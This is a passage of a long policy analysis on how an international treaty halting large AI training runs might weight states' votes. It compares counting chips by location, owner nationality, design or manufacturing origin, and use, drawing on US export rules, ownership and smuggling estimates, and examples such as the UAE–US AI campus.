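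The nationality test remained in force. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, which some exporters had doubted. Chinese AI companies had reportedly been buying advanced chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relays an estimate of hundreds of thousands of chips, but the figure comes from one unnamed source quoted in another newspaper. A location rule would count the chips held in Malaysia for Malaysia, while an ultimate-parent test would count them for China.

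Other American rules of 2026 combine nationality with location, and the results can look strange. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), Nvidia's H200 is more likely to be licensed for export to a Chinese company in China than to one elsewhere. Officials review exports of the chip to users in China case by case if the exporter meets a list of conditions, but they presume that they will refuse exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China.

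The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempted qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, provided the exporter reports the shipment. The American cloud company's Brazilian subsidiary could import the GPU under this exemption, but a Brazilian-owned data centre next door could not use it. The rule also requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that supplies more than about 760 H100e of compute to customers from China or the other embargoed states. Until then, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

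These rules show that officials and companies can work with an ultimate-parent test. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace each customer's ultimate beneficial owners, which many of them must do anyway. But the test is easier to apply to export controls than to voting. BIS can demand a licence if either the headquarters or the ultimate parent is in China, so it causes no problem if a company has its headquarters in one country and its ultimate parent in another. Under a voting rule, the Irish company's chips can't count in full for both Singapore and the Netherlands.

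### Joint ventures, special purpose vehicles and leases

Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal or financial criteria because it wants to know who controls the compute. It counts some hardware as a technology company's even though outside investors own part of it, as at some of xAI's data centres. Assigning voting weight to states would need stricter criteria.

Suppose an Emirati partner owns 60 percent of a joint venture with 200,000 H100e, and an American partner owns 40 percent and runs the site under a management contract. If chips are counted by the majority owner's nationality, they all count for the UAE. If they are counted by the manager's nationality, they all count for the United States. Splitting them by equity gives the UAE 120,000 and the United States 80,000.

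Splitting chips by equity tracks control less exactly than a majority test, but votes shift only in proportion to the shares sold. Under a majority test, a sale of 11 percent of the shares would move the votes for all 200,000 H100e, giving two governments a reason to interfere with the share price. The parties could use the equity split unless the contracts clearly gave one partner the power to decide what the machines run.

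A special purpose vehicle is a company that exists to hold one set of assets. A typical one might borrow money, buy chips and lease them all to a single AI developer. It has no staff and may be registered wherever is convenient, so its own nationality means very little. Accountants already have to decide which business should include such a company in its accounts. Under international standards, a business controls the vehicle if it directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's returns and is exposed to those returns. That business will often be the developer. A treaty could use the same test, but the accounts would be only partial evidence, since companies design these vehicles with accounting rules in mind.

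A nationality rule has to decide which leased chips count for the user's state rather than the owner's. Epoch AI credits rented cloud compute to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic appear to own very little of what they use. This is reasonable for a chip that a French developer rents by the hour, because the cloud company can rent it to somebody else tomorrow. It is less reasonable when the developer has exclusive use for five years of a chip that may last six. Accountants treat a lease for the major part of an asset's life much like a purchase, and a nationality rule could do the same by counting the chip for France. The Diffusion Rule avoided choosing between owner and operator, because although BIS wanted the chips' owner to apply for authorisation, both companies needed it if another company operated the chips.

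Many of these arrangements would not affect voting weight. For example, when an American fund leases American-owned chips to an American developer, every version of the test attributes the chips to the United States.

### Sovereign wealth funds

Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. If shareholders' states received votes in proportion to their holdings, a 1.5 percent stake in a company with 3 million H100e would credit Norway with 45,000 H100e. Similar stakes in all the listed hyperscalers would credit it with more compute than most states host.

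The shares are public property, so the state, unusually, owns part of the asset. But a 1.5 percent shareholder cannot start or stop a training run, and the fund's rules bar it from holding more than 10 percent of a listed company's voting shares. The United States can give the company binding orders without owning any shares. If voting weight should follow control, Norway should get none for these holdings.

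Gulf funds have invested directly in AI developers, including Abu Dhabi's MGX in OpenAI and Qatar's fund in Anthropic. These stakes would bring few votes even under a share test, because both developers rent most of their compute. But if a fund owned most of a cloud company, it would be the ultimate parent, and the company's chips would count for the fund's state.

Epoch AI finds that companies appear to own most of the projects even in governments' "sovereign AI" schemes, which it puts at around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Its "China" category likewise covers companies based in China and does not imply that the Chinese government owns their chips.

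### Subsidiaries under local law

A subsidiary has to obey the law of the country where it is incorporated, even when the parent's government orders the opposite. In June 1982 the United States tried to obstruct a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe by extending its ban on equipment for the Soviet Union to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Dresser Industries of Texas told its French subsidiary to stop work on compressors for the pipeline. The French government ordered the subsidiary to deliver them, and it did. The United States then cut off the subsidiary from American goods and technology.

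In September a Dutch court ordered another American-owned company, Sensor Nederland, to fulfil a contract despite the American ban. The company had been formed under Dutch law, so the court considered it Dutch and rejected the nationality principle as a basis for the ban. The United States lifted the measures in November.

This is strong evidence against treating a foreign subsidiary's assets as if they were in the parent's home country. A cloud region depends on its parent more than a compressor factory did, because the parent can withdraw software and access within minutes. But a host state determined to keep the site closed can do so without the parent's help.

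A nationality rule would give host states an incentive to nationalise foreign data centres. If Brazil seized an American data centre on its territory, the chips there would start to count towards Brazil's voting weight, whereas under a location rule they would already have counted. The treaty could leave the votes with the former owner's state until both governments had accepted the transfer, but the United States would then have votes based on chips that Brazil had taken.

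### Who operates the data centres outside the United States

Richardson and her co-authors have made the broadest attempt to measure how far location and company nationality diverge. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool followed by manual checks, and found 775 in 123 countries, all outside the United States. The data run to the third quarter of 2024 and include planned as well as existing sites. Since few owners publish chip counts, the researchers used investment as a proxy for compute. Investment across the projects totaled $360 billion.

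| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other companies in their own country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but account for nearly half of the investment, so their projects are evidently larger than average. Their true share of the investment could be as high as 84 percent if they turn out to operate every project in the last row, where the operator is unknown. Among projects with a known operator, their share is about 75 percent.

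The paper also states that foreign companies operate sites that account for about 53 percent of the value. That figure seems to include Chinese companies working inside China, where they are not foreign. Only 1 percent of the investment went to sites that Chinese companies run outside China, which puts the foreign total nearer 49 percent.

The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud services, so none of these figures measure ownership. Their list of American operators includes Equinix, which largely rents space and power to customers who bring their own servers. A voting rule based on who owns the chips could give quite different results at such sites. Investment is also a rough proxy, because it covers land and buildings, and many sites are ordinary data centres with few AI chips. China is probably undercounted for lack of public information.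 The world's stock of compute has also grown so fast that most of it is newer than the data.

Richardson and colleagues go on to estimate how much of the world's compute the United States could claim some authority over. They take an outside estimate that 54 percent of capacity stands on American soil and add the American-operated part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 76%

For AI data centres, the result is 80 percent. This figure includes foreign companies' machines in America as well as American companies' machines abroad, so it makes sense as a measure of legal reach but is not the American share under a nationality rule. If every state counted its compute this way, the shares would add up to well over 100 percent, because an American company's GPU in Brazil would appear in both the Brazilian and the American totals.

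### Switzerland, Vietnam and the limits of both counts

The Cambridge study *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, November 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data centre capacity. For each of 47 countries and territories, it records separately the elements that companies headquartered there supply and those with production or operations there. Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one has production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one element, while four have production or operations in Vietnam, including the assembly and testing of chips.

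Each element counts once per country, however many firms supply it, so the figures don't measure quantities and could not serve as voting weights. They do show that the gap between headquarters and territory is not limited to American cloud companies. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection alone establishes government control.

### Private chips and public votes

The main objection to a nationality rule is that it would give the United States voting weight for chips that belong to private companies. Microsoft's chips belong to Microsoft, whose shareholders live all over the world. The American government did not pay for them, and the company may refuse to do what the government wants, as it did over the emails in Dublin.

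Weighted votes have seldom required the state to own anything. Members of the International Energy Agency, for example, do not own the oil that their drivers burn, yet it counts toward their votes. The rule needs a government whose orders the company will obey, and the Dublin case is better evidence for such obedience than against it. Microsoft fought the warrant in American courts, under American law, for more than four years, but had to comply when Congress changed the law. A ban on large training runs would also be enforced through courts, fines and prison sentences.

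The reply works less well for compulsion. A government can forbid a company to train a model much more easily than it can make the company train a good one. The reply also assumes that the home state has some power over the company. A parent company may have its headquarters in a small country and nearly all its staff, customers and assets elsewhere, and it might leave if it received a hostile order. The home state would then resemble the flag states that the Rochdale committee described, which had large registered fleets but little ability to command them.

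Even with a strong home state, an American company can do a training run in Brazil only if both governments consent, or at least do not intervene.

### Two sets of books

Banking statisticians have long dealt with this double connection by keeping both counts. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks and unrelated to the American BIS, publishes two sets of figures on international lending. Its locational statistics assign a loan to the country where the lending office is located, while its consolidated statistics assign it to the home country of the banking group.

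If the London branch of a Japanese bank lends $100 million to a Brazilian company, the locational figures record the loan as a claim of banks in Britain, and the consolidated figures record it as a claim of Japanese banks. If the head office in Tokyo had first lent the branch the money, the locational figures would show two claims, one from Japan on Britain and one from Britain on Brazil. The consolidated figures would show only the claim on Brazil, because they leave out loans inside the group. A chip register would likewise need to leave out leases from a parent to its own subsidiary, to avoid counting the same machines twice.

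The locational statistics also record the nationality of the banks in each country, which allows a cross-tabulation. A chip register could do this by listing a host state and an owner's home state for every site. With three invented states and 100 million H100e, it might look like this:

| Million H100e | Owned by companies from X | Owned by companies from Y | Owned by companies from Z | Total by location |
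|---|---|---|---|---|
| In X | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| In Y | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| In Z | 15 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Total by nationality | 85 | 15 | 0 | 100 |

X has 50 percent by location and 85 percent by nationality. The table also shows that the host and the owner's home state are the same for 60 million H100e, so the dispute is over the other 40 million.

The Bank for International Settlements can publish both totals without choosing between them because they serve different purposes. The locational figures help to trace flows of money between countries, and the consolidated ones show which banking systems would suffer losses if borrowers failed to pay. A vote could use both totals by requiring a majority in each. If lifting the halt took two thirds by location and two thirds by nationality, X would pass the nationality count alone but would need either Y or Z to pass the location count. Y and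 Z together could not lift the halt without X. This matches the fact that training at a foreign-owned site needs both the host and the home state to agree, but it leaves Z with no weight in the nationality count.

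## Counting chips by where they were designed or made

Requiring one majority by location and another by nationality would give voting weight to each chip's host state and its owner's home state, but not to the states whose companies designed and built it. An origin rule counts chips for those states instead. The GPU in the Brazilian data centre would count for the United States if the rule went by design, or for Taiwan if it went by manufacture, and Brazil would get no voting weight for it.

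### Designers, factories and their suppliers

American companies design almost all of the world's AI chips. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world's stock at 17.1 million H100e, more than 60 percent of it from Nvidia. Google and Amazon supplied much of the remainder. Huawei's share is small but growing. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Even if all of them were 910Cs, its best model that year at about 0.8 H100e each, Huawei's output for 2024 and 2025 together would be at most about 800,000 H100e, or 5 percent of the world's stock, which leaves American designers with around 95 percent.

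A count by place of manufacture would give Taiwan nearly all of those votes, because TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Since 2025 TSMC has also made some in the United States. Those chips would count for the United States under a rule based on the factory's location, but for Taiwan under one based on the manufacturer's nationality. Design raises the same question, since Amazon's Trainium chips are designed by Annapurna Labs, an Israeli company that Amazon bought in 2015. An origin rule therefore still requires a choice between location and nationality.

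States whose companies supply memory and chipmaking equipment also have claims. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor and comes mostly from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese and American companies supply much of the other equipment. These states can also block sales. BIS notes that Japan added advanced chipmaking machines to its export control list in July 2023 and that the Netherlands did so in September 2024.

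To credit all of these states, the parties would have to divide each chip among them. Dividing it by value would bring back the defects of price as a measure, since Nvidia's profit margin would add to the American share. The shares also don't correspond to anything physical, because a chip without its memory is useless, however small the memory's share.

### Taiwan's votes

Taiwan has had no seat at the United Nations since 1971, when the General Assembly recognised the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. About a dozen states have diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory. If chips counted towards the voting weight of the place that made them, Taiwan would hold most of the votes. China would be unlikely to join a treaty in which Taiwan cast those votes, and the United States would not let Beijing cast them. If nobody cast them,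 the few chips made elsewhere would determine the outcome.

Taiwan belongs to some international bodies alongside China. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it takes part in the Pacific tuna commission's decisions as a "fishing entity". A compute treaty could use such a label, but Taiwan is one participant among many in those bodies, and the label would do little to make Beijing accept Taiwan holding a majority of the votes.

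### The foreign direct product rule

American law already treats origin as a reason to control chips abroad. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States applies its export controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The rule for advanced computing, in the text that BIS had in force in April 2026, works as follows:

| Step | Test | The GPU bound for Brazil |
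|---|---|---|
| 1. Type of product | It is an advanced chip on the American control list, or a listed computer or component | Passes |
| 2. American input | It is the direct product of listed technology or software under American export rules, or comes from a plant where an essential machine is the direct product of such American technology | Passes through Nvidia's design alone |
| 3. Destination | The seller knows that it is going to any location in the world | Passes |
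| 4. Licence | Separate rules for the product, country, buyer and use require one | Since November 2026, yes, unless the buyer qualifies for an exemption |

The first three steps establish American jurisdiction even though the GPU never enters the United States, but many sales under that jurisdiction need no licence.

The second step is very broad. Testing equipment counts as an essential machine, and a machine can count even if it was made in a foreign factory. The step can therefore cover even Huawei's chips, because SMIC, the Chinese company that makes many of them, has American equipment in its plants. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate American export rules. A voting rule modelled on this law would credit the United States with nearly every AI chip in the world, including China's own.

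Other governments have disputed the principle. In 1982, the American measures against the Siberian pipeline also covered foreign goods made with American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality.

### What a licence can require after delivery

An export licence can restrict for years what the buyer does with a chip. BIS's *§ 750.7 Issuance of licenses* limits each licence to the items, uses and parties in the application. The exporter must tell the buyer and the end users which conditions apply to them.

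The policy BIS adopted in January 2026 for H200-class chips going to China shows how detailed the conditions can be. The data centre must screen its customers, prevent unauthorised remote access, and limit the computing services it sells, including training. The exporter must list remote users from China and seven other places, and may ship at most half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to American customers.

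A separate programme, dating from 2024, lets approved data centres receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Their operators must admit American officials for on-site reviews, according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile. BIS may also want assurances from the host government. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that an operator may move chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites, and that BIS can limit how much computing power the operator provides to entities or countries of concern.

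These are real powers over use, but the sanctions behind them are weaker once the chips are installed. Under the 2019 text reproduced by LegalFix, BIS could revise, suspend or revoke a licence without notice, and could order back a shipment in transit. After a revocation, the holder had to return the licence. The text has no comparable provision for hardware already in a data centre.

BIS does seem to think it could go further and order operators to stop using chips they already have. When it confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies abroad needed licences, it told data centre operators that they did not have to stop using or servicing their chips "until further notice". The United States could punish an operator that ignored an order to stop, for instance by refusing it new chips, but would need the host state's help to turn the chips off.

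### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

On 19 November 2025 the United States approved chip sales to G42 of the UAE and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Under the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which is roughly 90,000 H100e, or half a percent of the world's stock. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not publish. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, was still urging the department to publish them.

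The terms that observers expected are better known. Chavez (2025), in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, listed usage logs, audits, a right of inspection for the United States, and a ban on Chinese technology and personnel. An earlier agreement between Microsoft and G42 gives some idea of how such terms might work. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and G42 agreed to screen out Chinese customers. A joint committee is meant to meet quarterly to check compliance, and a breach can lead to financial penalties and arbitration in London. The text is secret, and the agreement seems to cover only the systems Microsoft runs inside G42's data centres.

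The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule that took effect in July, lifted the licence requirement on advanced chips for the UAE's government agencies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence. The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they must apply to keep it if they have not become American companies by then.

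This last condition suggests that American officials do not regard control through a chip's origin as a full substitute for control through its owner's nationality. G42's chips already have an American origin, but the officials evidently see some further advantage in an American owner.

### Refusing the next shipment

The best argument for counting chips by origin is that buyers still depend on their supplier after the sale. The United States, as Nvidia's home state, can stop sales of new chips and spare parts, and can restrict software updates and technical help. How much this control matters depends on whether the rest of the world is still buying chips.

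Suppose a state loses its only supplier today. At most 9 percent of its chips fail each year, going by Meta's record, and the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year. The table compares the state's surviving chips with the holding it would have had if supplies had continued:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would have grown with the world's stock | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
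| Chip production has stopped, except to replace failures | 91% | 83% | 62% |

A supplier has great power over a state while chip production continues. Two years after the supplier cut it off, the state would have about an eighth of the compute it could have had with continued supply. It could hardly compete at the frontier, even though most of its old chips would still work.

A halt that covers chip factories removes most of this power, because nobody can buy new chips anyway. The supplier can still refuse to replace failed chips, which matters more as the hardware ages. After ten years without replacements, the state would have 39 percent of its original chips still working, or fewer if failures rise with age. But a large training run takes months, so a state that voted to resume and then lost its supplier could finish the run long before it ran short of working chips.

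### Buyers without votes

A supplier has power over future deliveries but does not possess the chips it has already sold. Nvidia has been paid for the GPU in Brazil, and the chip's owner decides from day to day what it computes. Licence conditions may limit that choice, but they don't let the origin state start a training run on the chip.

An origin rule would also create odd incentives. If an Indian company bought 100,000 H100e from Nvidia and installed them in India, the purchase would add to the American vote and dilute everyone else's, including India's. India could gain voting weight only by designing its own chips, which would take many years and might produce worse ones.

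If votes depended on where chips were designed, the United States would hold almost all of them and China the rest. Other members would have to admit inspectors and enforce the halt in return for a few basic votes at most, so most states would have little reason to join. A state that stayed out could host companies that wanted to keep training. The treaty needs importing states because they can host data centres, but an origin rule would give them no votes for doing so.

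### Huawei and Nvidia in China

China is the hardest test of the rule because it has its own chip industry and still relies heavily on foreign designs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source of these companies' compute, at least by rated speed.

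American designs probably still supplied more than half of China's computing power. Epoch AI's estimates imply a total of roughly 2 million H100e for China, including smuggled chips, and Huawei's output of at most 800,000 H100e would be at most 40 percent of that. This is a rough estimate, because Epoch AI doesn't give percentages for the two suppliers.

A count by designer would give the United States votes for all of those American-designed chips, though they are in China and used by Chinese companies. Designing the chips gives the United States little control over them, as its export policy has shown. In 2025 it tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20, and official exports to China paused. That reduced new deliveries and helped Huawei into first place, but it did not give the United States any way to switch off the Nvidia chips already there.

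Counting chips by where they were made would give even stranger results. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. This Chinese chip would count for Taiwan, or for South Korea if the count were based on where the memory was made. Huawei had stockpiled such parts and smuggled some of them, so Taiwan and South Korea could gain votes from sales that export controls were supposed to prevent.

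Huawei now depends more on SMIC for its dies, but memory remains a bottleneck. Epoch AI's median estimates for 2026 are:

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Compute | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 percent even at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. About 510,000 of Huawei's chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. These include its faster 910Cs, so they account for more than two fifths of its compute. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Adding smuggled HBM equal to ten times Huawei's usable domestic supply in 2028 would raise its output that year to only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

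These projections assume that American controls still keep the best lithography machines out of China. If they are right, a rolling census that counted chips by where they were designed would shrink China's voting weight even as its companies kept buying and running American chips. The United States could hold down China's vote by restricting its access to memory and chipmaking machines. China would be foolish to sign, and without China the halt would leave out the state most able to challenge the American lead.

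### Consent from the suppliers

Origin works better as a basis for requiring supplier states' consent than for assigning votes. Lifting the halt would then take a weighted vote, with the weights set by some other rule, and the main supplier states would also have to agree before deliveries of new chips resumed. A consent requirement suits chipmaking because the Netherlands can hold up production by withholding ASML's machines, however small its fraction of a finished chip might be, and nobody would have to calculate that fraction.

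The consent should cover only new chips, parts and support. If it also covered training on existing hardware, suppliers would have a veto over machines they had already sold. With the narrower version, after a successful vote a state could use the chips it already had, but might have to wait for more.

Nuclear trade has a similar arrangement. American cooperation agreements generally require a partner to obtain consent before it enriches or reprocesses material supplied by the United States, and let the United States demand the material back if the partner explodes a nuclear device. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves some seats on its board for members advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of source materials such as uranium, but each of those members has one vote, whatever it exports.

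Supplier consent would let any one of several states hold up new deliveries to extract an unrelated concession, but these states can already do that under their own export laws. A treaty would gain more if they promised to use those laws to refuse sales to any state that resumes training before the vote passes, and to stop using the halt as a ground for refusal afterwards. Taiwan could make the same promise by declaration, as Scher and colleagues propose for their treaty, without anyone having to decide who casts its votes.

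## What each rule gives: world shares and a Gulf data centre

Researchers have published enough estimates to give rough shares for the United States and China under most of these rules. There is much less evidence for states that mainly host foreign-owned chips, such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia, so for them it is easier to start from individual data centres.

### American and Chinese shares

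| Rule | United States | China | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 72% | About 10% | Chips acquired from 2022 to mid-2026 |
| Nationality | 71% for five hyperscalers alone | Just over 5%, without smuggled chips | Chips sold by the end of 2025 |
| Origin, by design | About 95% | About 5% | Chips made by the end of 2025 |
| Use | 38% for five AI developers alone | No estimate | Chips running at the end of 2025 |

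The location figures are Epoch AI's customs-based estimate of October 2026. Factories in Taiwan package almost all advanced AI chips, as 何 notes, so the researchers could trace the chips through trade records.

For nationality, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that xAI's two data centres in Memphis held about 550,000 H100e, nearly 3 percent of the total, which brings the American share to at least 74 percent. The upper limit is 92 percent, which would require American companies to own everything that Epoch AI does not attribute to China. That is very unlikely, because the remainder includes "sovereign AI" projects in other countries.

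These two rows describe different dates. The location count runs about six months later, and the United States took 78 percent of the compute added in the first half of 2026, according to 何. If the world's stock was growing 2.6-fold a year, those additions made up 38 percent of the mid-2026 total, so the American share by location at the end of 2025 was:

(72 − 0.38 × 78) ÷ 0.62 ≈ 68%

On the same date, then, the United States had about 68 percent by location and at least 74 percent by nationality.

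Coverage also differs. The ownership data includes only chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, counted when the manufacturer sells them. Epoch AI puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, higher than the 15 million it reported in January 2026. If chips take three months to start running after a sale, about 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025, or about 12 million if they take six months.

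For China, the treatment of smuggled chips matters most. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 raises China's share by nationality from just over 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent, and the ends of the range give shares of about 7 and 13 percent. The range is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected, so Epoch AI allows for detection rates from 10 to 80 percent.

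Customs records can miss some of the same chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. A count based on China's imports would credit those servers to China, while one based on Malaysia's exports would leave most of them in Malaysia. In the largest American smuggling indictment, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap amounts to about 180,000 H100e, or almost 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which is a small amount for China but probably a large one for Malaysia.

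An earlier study of where compute is located gives a similar share for the United States and a higher one for China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) put about 75 percent of AI supercomputer performance in the United States and 15 percent in China. It covered large systems that the researchers could identify individually, not all chips. It also found that companies' share of AI compute had risen from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. The public sector owns the remaining fifth, and for most of that compute the owner and the host are probably the same state.

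If lifting the halt required two thirds of the votes, the United States could do it alone under a location, nationality or origin rule. Under a location rule at the end of 2025, though, its share would have been only a percentage point or two above that threshold, which is well within the error of these estimates.

### Why hosts have more at stake

Moving from a location rule to a nationality rule multiplies a state's weight by:

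compute its companies own anywhere ÷ compute on its territory

For the United States at the end of 2025, this factor was between about 1.1 and 1.35. For other hosts it is usually well below 1. Leaving aside Chinese companies in China, domestic companies ran sites that made up between 11 and 47 percent of the data centre investment Richardson and colleagues found outside the United States, depending on who runs the sites with no known operator. The average host would therefore keep roughly a tenth to a half of its weight, if operators own the chips they run and few of these domestic companies own chips abroad.

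The choice of rule matters less for the United States than for a host, at least at a two-thirds threshold, even though the American change is larger in percentage points. The United States gains at least six points, while all the states other than the United States and China have only about 18 percent between them by location. But the extra points would not let the United States do anything it could not already do with two thirds, whereas a host that lost nine tenths of its weight would have almost nothing to bargain with.

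Some hosts have bought chips through their own companies, and a nationality rule favours those rich enough to do so. If Saudi Arabia's Humain installs at home the roughly 90,000 H100e that the United States approved for it in November 2025, they will count for Saudi Arabia by both location and nationality. Chips that an American cloud company installs in Saudi Arabia would count for it only by location.

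Malaysia is more exposed. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, runs data centres there, and Nvidia inspectors catalogued about 86,000 of its GPUs, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. Those GPUs come to perhaps 190,000 H100e if the mix of models matches what Epoch AI assumes for the company's other chips. A location rule would credit those in Malaysia to Malaysia, while a nationality rule would credit them to Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, so about 50,000 were unaccounted for. Epoch AI treats the gap as weak evidence of smuggling and says that possibly none of the missing chips went to China. A census by location would still have to assign them to a country or leave them out.

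### Counting chips by who uses them

A use rule, which would count the GPU in Brazil for its customer's home state, France, gives very different results from an ownership count if both are broken down by company. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) states that cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, with SpaceX and CoreWeave added in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

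| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. All five developers are American, and so are the main companies they rent from, so replacing a nationality rule with a use rule would leave most of this compute attributed to the United States.

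Nobody has published a comparable breakdown of the other 62 percent. Much of it serves cloud customers, advertising systems and smaller AI companies. Google devotes about half of its AI compute to its cloud business. That would be around 2 million running H100e, as much as China's entire holding. Part of it runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers, but the rest could serve companies in any country. A treaty that counted compute by use would need the customer lists of every large cloud company.

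It would also have to say who the user is. Suppose a German bank sends questions to an OpenAI model that Microsoft hosts on its own chips. The bank benefits, OpenAI made the model, and Microsoft controls the machine. Epoch AI faced a similar question in its own data. It counts the compute that cloud companies use to sell access to Anthropic's models as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it, but leaves the equivalent compute out of OpenAI's total. Such decisions can change a developer's total by 10 to 25 percent. For a vote, it makes sense to treat the company whose contract lets it decide what the chip runs as the user, which in the bank example is Microsoft.

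Counting only the chips that customers use for training, the activity the halt restricts, would leave almost nobody with a vote on whether to resume the large training runs, because the halt would already have ended them.

China has the most to gain from a use rule. Lennart Heim pointed out on ChinaTalk that a company doesn't need AI chips in its own basement, because it can connect to them remotely in Malaysia or elsewhere. When Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April 2026, American export controls generally allowed Chinese customers to rent compute abroad, with some restrictions on end use. Since November, larger rentals have required a licence. The size of China's gain is unknown, because Epoch AI's figure for Chinese ownership leaves out capacity rented abroad and its user estimates so far cover only American developers (*AI Chip Users* (2026)). The United States could reduce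 the gain by refusing licences.

A rack in Malaysia could count for Malaysia by location, Singapore by nationality, the United States by design or China by use.

Rental contracts can also change much faster than buildings or ownership. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e. Both companies are American, so the deal would not have moved any votes, but with a foreign tenant it would have transferred about 1.5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 without anyone touching a machine. If a single census date fixed the votes, buying them could be remarkably cheap. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $2 an hour for each H100e in 2024. At that price, one percent of the world's stock for one day would cost:

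200,000 H100e × 24 hours × $2 = $9.6 million

Cloud companies could hardly free up so much capacity for a day, but existing customers could get much the same result by signing their contracts through a subsidiary in another country, which would cost them only some legal advice. Averaging use over a year would raise the rental cost of each percentage point to about $3.5 billion, but it wouldn't stop customers from using subsidiaries, so a use rule would need an ultimate-parent test for customers as well.

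### The UAE–US AI Campus

Companies from different states fill these roles at the large campus under construction in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, is a $30 billion project, according to The Straits Times.

| Role | Company | State |
|---|---|---|
| Building the site | Khazna Data Centers, part of G42 | UAE |
| Paying for the buildings | G42 | UAE |
| Operating the cluster | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
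| Supplying the chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Network and security technology | Cisco | United States |

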